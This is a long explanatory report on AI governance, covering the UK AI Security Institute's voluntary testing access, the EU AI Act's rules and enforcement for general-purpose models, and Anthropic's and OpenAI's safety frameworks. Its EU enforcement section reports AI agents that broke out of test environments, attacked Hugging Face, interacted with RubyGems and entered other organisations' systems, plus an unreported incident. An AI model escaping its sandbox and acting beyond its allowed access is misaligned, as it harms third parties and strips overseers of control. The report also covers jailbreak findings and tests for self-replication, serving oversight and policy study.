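The testing agreement had no legal force. Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but that they had entered it in good faith. In December the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ministers had not legislated because an Act of Parliament takes about a year on average and she expected the next models within six months. This is a good argument for starting with a voluntary agreement, but a much weaker one for still relying on it three years later.

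### Whether companies kept the promise

The AI Safety Institute took over the taskforce's staff and, like the taskforce, depends on the companies for access to their models. It can test a model that a developer provides, publish some of its findings and advise the developer to fix a problem, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model or stop a release.

When Clifford described the agreement, he mentioned no minimum period for testing and no duty to act on the results. Suppose a company gives the institute a model three days before launch, and the testers find that a simple trick defeats its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. If the company launches anyway and says it will fix the problem later, it has still let the government test the model before release.

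In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing models before release. In May he wrote that the companies had shown "real engagement" with this work. The same month MPs said they were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on the next government to name any company that had refused access and publish its reasons for refusing.

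Both accounts could be true, since a company can negotiate for months without handing over a model. Clifford had warned that access agreements were "hugely complex" because they involved trade secrets and security, so a delay was not necessarily a refusal. But Hogarth did not say which companies had provided which models, or for how long, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was negotiating slowly or had broken its promise.

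Naming the companies would have helped, and it needed no new law. But the institute relied on the companies' goodwill for access, and it risked losing that access if it embarrassed them. MPs had less to lose, which is probably why the demand to name them came from MPs. Access had improved by the end of the year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

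Some useful tests needed no special access. In its first published results, from April 2024, the institute examined models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

### The AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This reversed part of Clifford's answer to the summit's critics, in which he had described bias as a safety risk. The institute still addresses some questions about AI's effects on society, however. In October 2026 it was featuring a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which its researchers had published in the journal *Science*.

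The institute's budget has grown modestly since the taskforce's first year. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about eight times the US centre's $10 million a year, or roughly $80 million. That is about £62 million at $1.30 to the pound, compared with an average of £50 million a year under the original plan. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest an additional £120 million in the institute.

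In early 2024 Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. By 2026 the institute's total staff was more than three times the size of the US centre's.

### What its tests showed by 2026

The institute has run similar tests on many models over several years, so it can now measure trends. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute's researchers had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they had revised their estimate of the doubling time to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

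At the slower rate, if a model can handle a one-hour task today, its successor in two years could handle an eight-hour task. At one doubling every five months, task length would double 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 times in two years, reaching about 28 hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a government planning its cyber defences would want to know which rate applies.

The researchers also compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with models that companies keep private. Through most of 2025, the best open models matched the cyber abilities of private models released six to ten months earlier. In 2026 two new Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrowed the gap to four to seven months. So if testers find a dangerous cyber ability in a new private model, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. Such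 findings are especially useful to a body without legal powers, because officials can act on the warning even if the developer does nothing.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute's tests have also found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Its free testing software, Inspect, is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including in the United States. The department could not have run such tests or built such software in June 2023.

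Measuring what a model can do is easier than establishing that it is safe. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they were highly uncertain about this. They also told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A larger testing budget would not by itself fix that, because the techniques themselves need more research.

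### Seventeen days without access

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the UK institute's testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers got their access back after 17 days.

The interruption was short, but it showed, as the 2024 dispute had not, that even a company that wants to cooperate may have to choose between a promise to Britain and a request from its home government. If an American review took the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the company released the model straight afterwards, the British institute would have no time to test it first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support private testing firms, for instance by helping to set the standards for certifying them.

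MPs wanted legal powers instead. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents or any action when the government and the company assessed a model differently. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the MPs proposed a separate regulator that could pause risky training and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The institute would provide the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the regulator would enforce their decision.

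Keeping the two bodies apart has a practical benefit, since researchers at a company may speak more freely to a scientist than to someone who can block their product. That benefit would shrink if the scientist had to pass everything on to the regulator. British law has limited reach because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might respond by launching there later than elsewhere.

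Burnham has also been seeking an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, four years after Bletchley.

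## The EU AI Act and the dispute over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is the kind of law that British ministers kept postponing. It gives officials in Brussels the power to examine the most capable general-purpose models, order changes to them and fine their developers, though they have had these powers only since August 2026. In November 2023, three of the largest member states tried to replace the binding rules for such models with codes of conduct.

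### A draft that sorted AI by its use

Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from a research centre at Stanford University, dates the Commission's first draft to April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT. The Commission modelled it on product-safety law and sorted AI systems by the risk of what people would use them for. Seekins, in *Promoting innovation, mitigating risk*, describes four categories:

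| Category | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Ban |
| High risk | Recruitment software | Allowed if the system meets set requirements and passes an assessment before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots | Allowed if users get certain information |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other systems | No restrictions |

The draft categorised systems by their intended purpose, and a language model doesn't have one. Suppose one firm uses a model to build a tool that shortlists job applicants, and another uses the same model to build a video game character. The shortlisting tool would have been high-risk and the game character would not. The first firm would have had to document training data it had never seen and test for flaws it could not fix. The model's developer could do both, but the draft would not have required it to, because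 it had not sold a recruitment tool.

### The Council's fix and Parliament's

The Council of member states' ministers agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" that others might use for high-risk tasks, but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply. A developer could avoid them by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith, although this would do little to stop a recruiter from using the model for hiring anyway.

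Parliament went much further in June 2023, putting duties directly on developers of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of their training data, test their models, document them for firms that built on them, and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the Act, said that the time for guidelines and principles "is over", according to Seekins.

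The duties Parliament proposed applied to small developers as well as large ones. This was consistent, since a recruitment firm needs the same information about its model whoever made it, but it gave European start-ups a strong reason to object.

### Ten developers measured against Parliament's draft

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. A day later, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) reported how close ten developers already were to meeting the draft's requirements.

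The four Stanford researchers found 22 requirements for foundation models in the draft and chose the 12 they could assess from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They scored each requirement from 0 to 4, so a developer could score up to 48. Two of the researchers scored everything independently, and all four then settled the differences. The two scorers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scoring in Wang and colleagues' later study of the White House commitments implies a lower kappa of about 0.5.

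Tech Brew (2023) reported the totals for four of the models, and Techzine's *Research* reported that three others scored less than 10:

| Model | Developer | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and the BigScience project | 36 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Under 10 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | Under 10 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Under 10 |

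The remaining three developers scored at least a quarter of the points but less than three quarters.

Developers did worst on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required them to explain which risks they had left unaddressed and why, but none of the ten did. Klyman told Axios that because developers often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023).

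Developers' scores depended heavily on how they released their models. EleutherAI, a research group that published its GPT-NeoX model openly, got 19 of 20 points for data and computing. Google, which kept PaLM 2 private, got 11 of 12 for deployment, because a company that controls access to its model can monitor how people use it.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's scores on every requirement would get 42 points. That total is somewhat optimistic, because it combines BLOOM's openness with OpenAI's control. The researchers also left out some of the most demanding requirements because nobody could check them from outside. They acknowledged that their scores therefore understate how hard the whole draft would be to meet.

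The assessment is best read as a measure of how little a European firm could find out about a model before building on it. A low score did not mean that a model was dangerous. Anthropic scored under 10, but Wang and colleagues later gave it 80% on the White House commitments, which dealt much more with safety testing and much less with data and energy.

### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

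In autumn 2023 negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission were moving towards a compromise. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, they had agreed on a tiered approach with stricter controls for the most powerful models. On 7 November Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings, proposed a way to enforce this approach. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate developers and could demand access to their models. "High-impact" models would also undergo adversarial testing.

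Eleven days later, Italy, France and Germany issued *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments use to float a position. The three governments supported a comprehensive law on AI systems, but for foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead of binding rules. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that under the proposal a European body would draw up guidelines, and penalties could follow only after repeated breaches of the code.

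They mainly argued that the Act should regulate applications because the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as ITPro quoted them. They also opposed "un-tested norms" for models and feared that paperwork would stifle innovation.

France, Germany and Italy also objected to the tiers. They argued that if only the largest developers, which were mostly American, had to follow the rules, customers might trust the smaller European ones less, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. This argument seems weak, since a small developer that wanted customers' trust could follow the same rules voluntarily.

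The governments were also protecting companies at home. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The best known were Mistral in France, then about seven months old, and Aleph Alpha in Germany, whose Luminous model had done very badly in the Stanford assessment. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should remain a product-safety law. He reasoned that firms required to make their AI products safe would choose models that helped them do it, and that developers would compete to supply those models. He said rules for the models themselves would mostly burden newcomers, because large American companies could afford lawyers.

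Mensch's argument depends on buyers being able to compare models, but the Stanford researchers had just found that most developers did not disclose enough for that. Market pressure also does not address harms to people who are not part of the sale. If a model helps someone write malware, the victim has no contract with the developer or with anyone who chose the model.

Supporters of binding duties replied within days. In ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that an Act that didn't cover foundation models would be "a historic failure". Their better argument was that a recruitment firm can't repair the model it uses. A few rules for a handful of developers could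 be cheaper overall than making thousands of small firms each investigate the same model.

Reuters' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that the agreement between the three governments should speed up the negotiations, while Taylor Wessing thought the U-turn could endanger the whole Act. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after the non-paper.

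### Two tiers of duties

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The second tier covers models with *systemic risk*. In the Act this means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Developers of these models must also:

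- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, some open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of open models must always publish the training summary and respect copyright.

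The three governments had wanted a code with little legal backing. The final Act gives the code a statutory basis, but it places a far lighter burden on smaller developers than Parliament proposed. Parliament would have required every foundation model developer to reduce foreseeable risks, whereas the Act requires this only of developers in the upper tier. The recruitment firm in the earlier example gets some of the information it needs but must still meet the high-risk duties for its own product.

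The argument about European champions soon looked weaker. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. This annoyed members of Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of large American companies, though it didn't show that the start-ups' objections were wrong.

### 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

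The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic-risk capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, for example because it has very many users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

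Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. That is twice the EU threshold but only a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under Biden's executive order. OpenAI has never published the figure, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. An error by a factor of three could put GPT-4 below the EU threshold, but it would not put the model above the US one.

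The company in the licensing example had 25,000 chips that together performed 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would cross the two thresholds at very different points in its training run:

- EU: 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days
- US: 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The US order required developers to report on models above its threshold. The EU Act sets a threshold ten times lower and requires developers to test models above it and reduce the risks. However, Biden's order also covered large computing clusters and narrow biological models, which the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not cover.

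Legislators set the compute threshold to capture roughly the best models of 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, so the upper tier no longer contains only frontier models. The threshold can also miss capable models. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the licensing example, a developer in 2026 could match GPT-4 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission can help correct both errors by adding or exempting individual models, but someone has to assess each one.

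### Forty people for the safety rules

Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that the Act would change powerful companies' conduct only if the EU gave its enforcers technical resources and talent. The Commission opened the AI Office within its digital policy department in 2024 and planned to give it more than 140 staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández wrote in Agence Europe that the office had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

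The office therefore roughly reached its planned size, but most of the posts were for other work, such as supporting research and promoting the use of AI. Forty people for a market of 27 countries is fewer than the 50 data scientists and machine learning experts Ofcom had in 2023. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was adding staff as enforcement began.

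The office also draws on outside experts. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Members serve two-year terms, and most work in universities. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, and it held a special meeting in October 2026 on models that had escaped their developers' control. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

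Part-time advisers can advise the office on which tests to run, but it still needs a permanent team to run them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is building secure environments to test advanced models itself. Until those are ready, it depends heavily on developers' documents and outside evaluators.

### A code in place of standards

The Act states developers' duties in general terms. For instance, a developer must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the text does not specify which tests are enough. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details eventually. Until then, developers can use a code of practice that independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups.

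The code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law, but must show in some other way that it does.

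The code means that a small office does not have to invent every test. But each signatory writes its own framework for managing severe risks, as several had already done voluntarily. Officials then have to judge whether that framework is demanding enough, which takes expertise they are short of. Still, a signatory that ignores its framework now risks a legal investigation. Under the non-paper's plan, it would have faced that risk only after breaking the code repeatedly.

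There is no comparable code for high-risk uses, and the rules for them were delayed because standards were missing. Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, still opposed postponing the Act and insisted that standards and national authorities had to be ready. Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

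National authorities will enforce most of those rules. Governments had to designate these authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. A year later the Commission was still reminding member states to designate them properly and give them adequate resources, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Software that manages workers can count as high-risk under the Act. If an algorithm cuts the hours of a shop worker in Lyon, she will have a stronger claim on a regulator than the British worker in AWO's example. But she has to wait until the end of 2027, and her regulator may lack the staff to help her.

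The amendments that delayed these rules also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

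### The first requests for information

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

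An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules, including those on how developers must provide technical access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how a company can respond to findings against it. The British AI Security Institute has to negotiate all of this with each developer.

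The AI Office sent its first formal requests that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the weekend when Virkkunen announced them. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the office.

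Many summaries were missing, even though the duty to provide them had applied to new models for a year and is one of the easiest to check. During that year the office could only encourage compliance. In the requests, the office sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A regulator could not have found those three cases without the company's records.

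OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

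*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to report an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A legal duty to report is useful here because it gives the Commission grounds to ask why the company said nothing. But it works only if the company notices the incident and recognises that it has to report it.

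### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in an isolated environment, so the companies can argue that the attacks came from ordinary internal tests that went wrong.

The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* and other reports of Euronews' coverage, one official took the narrower position that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

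Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that applying the office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Act is product legislation, and most of its concepts depend on a product having been put on the market.

The Commission's position is more convincing if the developer already sells the model in Europe and is testing it again, or if it used the same faulty procedures for models it sells. The position is harder to defend if the developer never releases the model. Even then, an agent attacking a real company's servers doesn't look much like the laboratory research that legislators wanted to protect. A court might agree and still find that legislators had not written that distinction into the Act.

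Withdrawing a model from the market would be a poor remedy in any case. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their promises under the code, and possibly restricting models' internet access until the companies fix their safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache, thought the office already had the legal powers but said it needed political backing, resources and technical expertise from the Commission.

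On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The report added that the investigations could increase tension with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

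## The safety policies the AI companies wrote for themselves

In late 2023, when no law required it, Anthropic and OpenAI published the kind of safety framework that the EU later asked for in its code of practice.

Both companies made conditional promises. Each company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, decides in advance which results would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, and promises to add stronger safeguards or stop if a model gets those results. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise. For example, someone who thinks no model will ever help build a biological weapon can accept a promise that applies only if one does.

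### What experts already agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run in April and May 2023, that asked experts what the leading AI companies should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 people and received 51 replies. Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

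Besides the risk assessments, outside audits and red-teaming for which Anderljung and colleagues cited this survey, four practices had the support of 98%, which is everyone but one person:

- evaluating dangerous capabilities;
- restricting how people can use powerful models;
- monitoring models after release;
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

Support for pausing development when a model shows "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" averaged 1.6. Support for notifying a government before deploying a new model averaged 0.9, and notifying other AI companies came last at 0.4. Company staff gave government notification only 0.5 on average, against 1.5 from academics, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

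Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggest that future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. The survey therefore shows a consensus within a small field that overlapped heavily with the industry.

The abstract wording helped produce that consensus. Two people can agree that a company should pause when capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous but disagree about when that is. Schuett and colleagues expected the abstract statements to attract more agreement than detailed ones would have. They also called for more work on what companies should do after a bad test result.

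### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. The founders said it would advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection (Anthropic, 2023). They also planned a public library of tests and secure ways to exchange information about risks.

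Membership was open to companies that developed and deployed frontier models and showed a strong commitment to safety. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition excluded every model they had already released. The White House's July text had the same problem.

In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation that would help craft regulation. The founders presented it as a way to share expertise. It could easily be both, since whoever writes the standard tests also influences any law that relies on them. The founders announced no power to inspect or penalise members, so each company still had to decide what to do about a bad test result.

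### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) responded two months later with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The policy dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

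A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was not reliable enough to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it met either of two conditions:

- Access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks.
- It succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

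The conditions applied to any capability that someone could bring out in the model with further work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic included this because someone who stole a model could cheaply fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The level therefore depended on what the model could do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts improvements in training methods as well as additional computing. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a test triggers at 10 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 60. A model tested at 9.9 units passes, then fails the next test at 39.6 units, still well short of 60.

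This works only if the margin really is sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted on its policy updates page that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

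Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered before the next level's security was ready. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board every quarter on how well Anthropic was complying with the policy. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

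### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. In Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, said, "We really need to have science."

OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. It would do this before and after adding safeguards. In cyberattacks, for example, a model would score high if it could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. It would score critical if it could do this across all software, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

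| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; persuasion; autonomy |
| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including every twofold increase in effective compute |
| What blocks release | Experts can get seriously dangerous help from an ASL-3 model despite its safeguards | Any score above medium after safeguards |
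| What stops training | A model nears the next level before its security is ready | A score of critical after safeguards |
| Role of the board | Approves changes to the policy; receives test results | Can reverse the chief executive's decisions |

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and recommend what to do, but the chief executive would decide and could act without waiting for the group. Independent auditors would check the scores at intervals the group set, or when the company's leaders or board asked.

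In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high. For example, a model could be rated critical for autonomy if it could steal its own weights despite OpenAI's existing security, but by the time testers confirmed this, it might be too late to stop the model. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by promising to act on forecasts as well as test results, which helps only if the forecasts are good. Mowshowitz also warned that the framework relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

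### One model under both policies

Halfway through training, testers of the vaccine assistant from the licensing example might find that without safeguards it would give someone who has taken an introductory biology course much better help in making a known pathogen than a search engine could.

Under Anthropic's policy, this triggers the ASL-3 warning. Training can continue if the company has already defined ASL-4 and secured the weights against criminals and other non-state attackers. If not, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was too cautious, it writes a better one and updates the policy before resuming. If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model has already passed ASL-3, Anthropic locks down the weights, and its senior staff consider deleting them.

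OpenAI would rate the same model as high risk for weapons of mass destruction before safeguards. It would also have to strengthen its security, but it could continue training. So if both companies were behind on security, Anthropic's promise would require it to halt training, while OpenAI has promised only to have the security ready by the time a model reaches high risk.

The two policies have more similar rules for releasing a model. Anthropic's policy requires that world-class experts spend at least dozens of hours attacking the assistant with its safeguards on and fail to get seriously dangerous help. OpenAI's requires safeguards that lower the model's risk score to medium. Under either policy, the company could release a restricted version to vetted scientists, but publishing the weights would be very hard, as it would be under a licence.

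If a later version could help anyone, even someone with no training in biology, to make the pathogen, OpenAI would score it as critical. The company would then have to stop developing it until safeguards brought the score down to high, although work to make it safer could continue. Much still depends on the judgment of someone at the company, who must decide whether the model's help is "meaningfully" better than a search engine's and whose employer has spent heavily on the model.

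### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI gave its board the power to reverse the chief executive's decisions less than a month after an earlier board had tried and failed to dismiss him.

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could remove the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and only one of the four directors who had removed him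 kept a seat.

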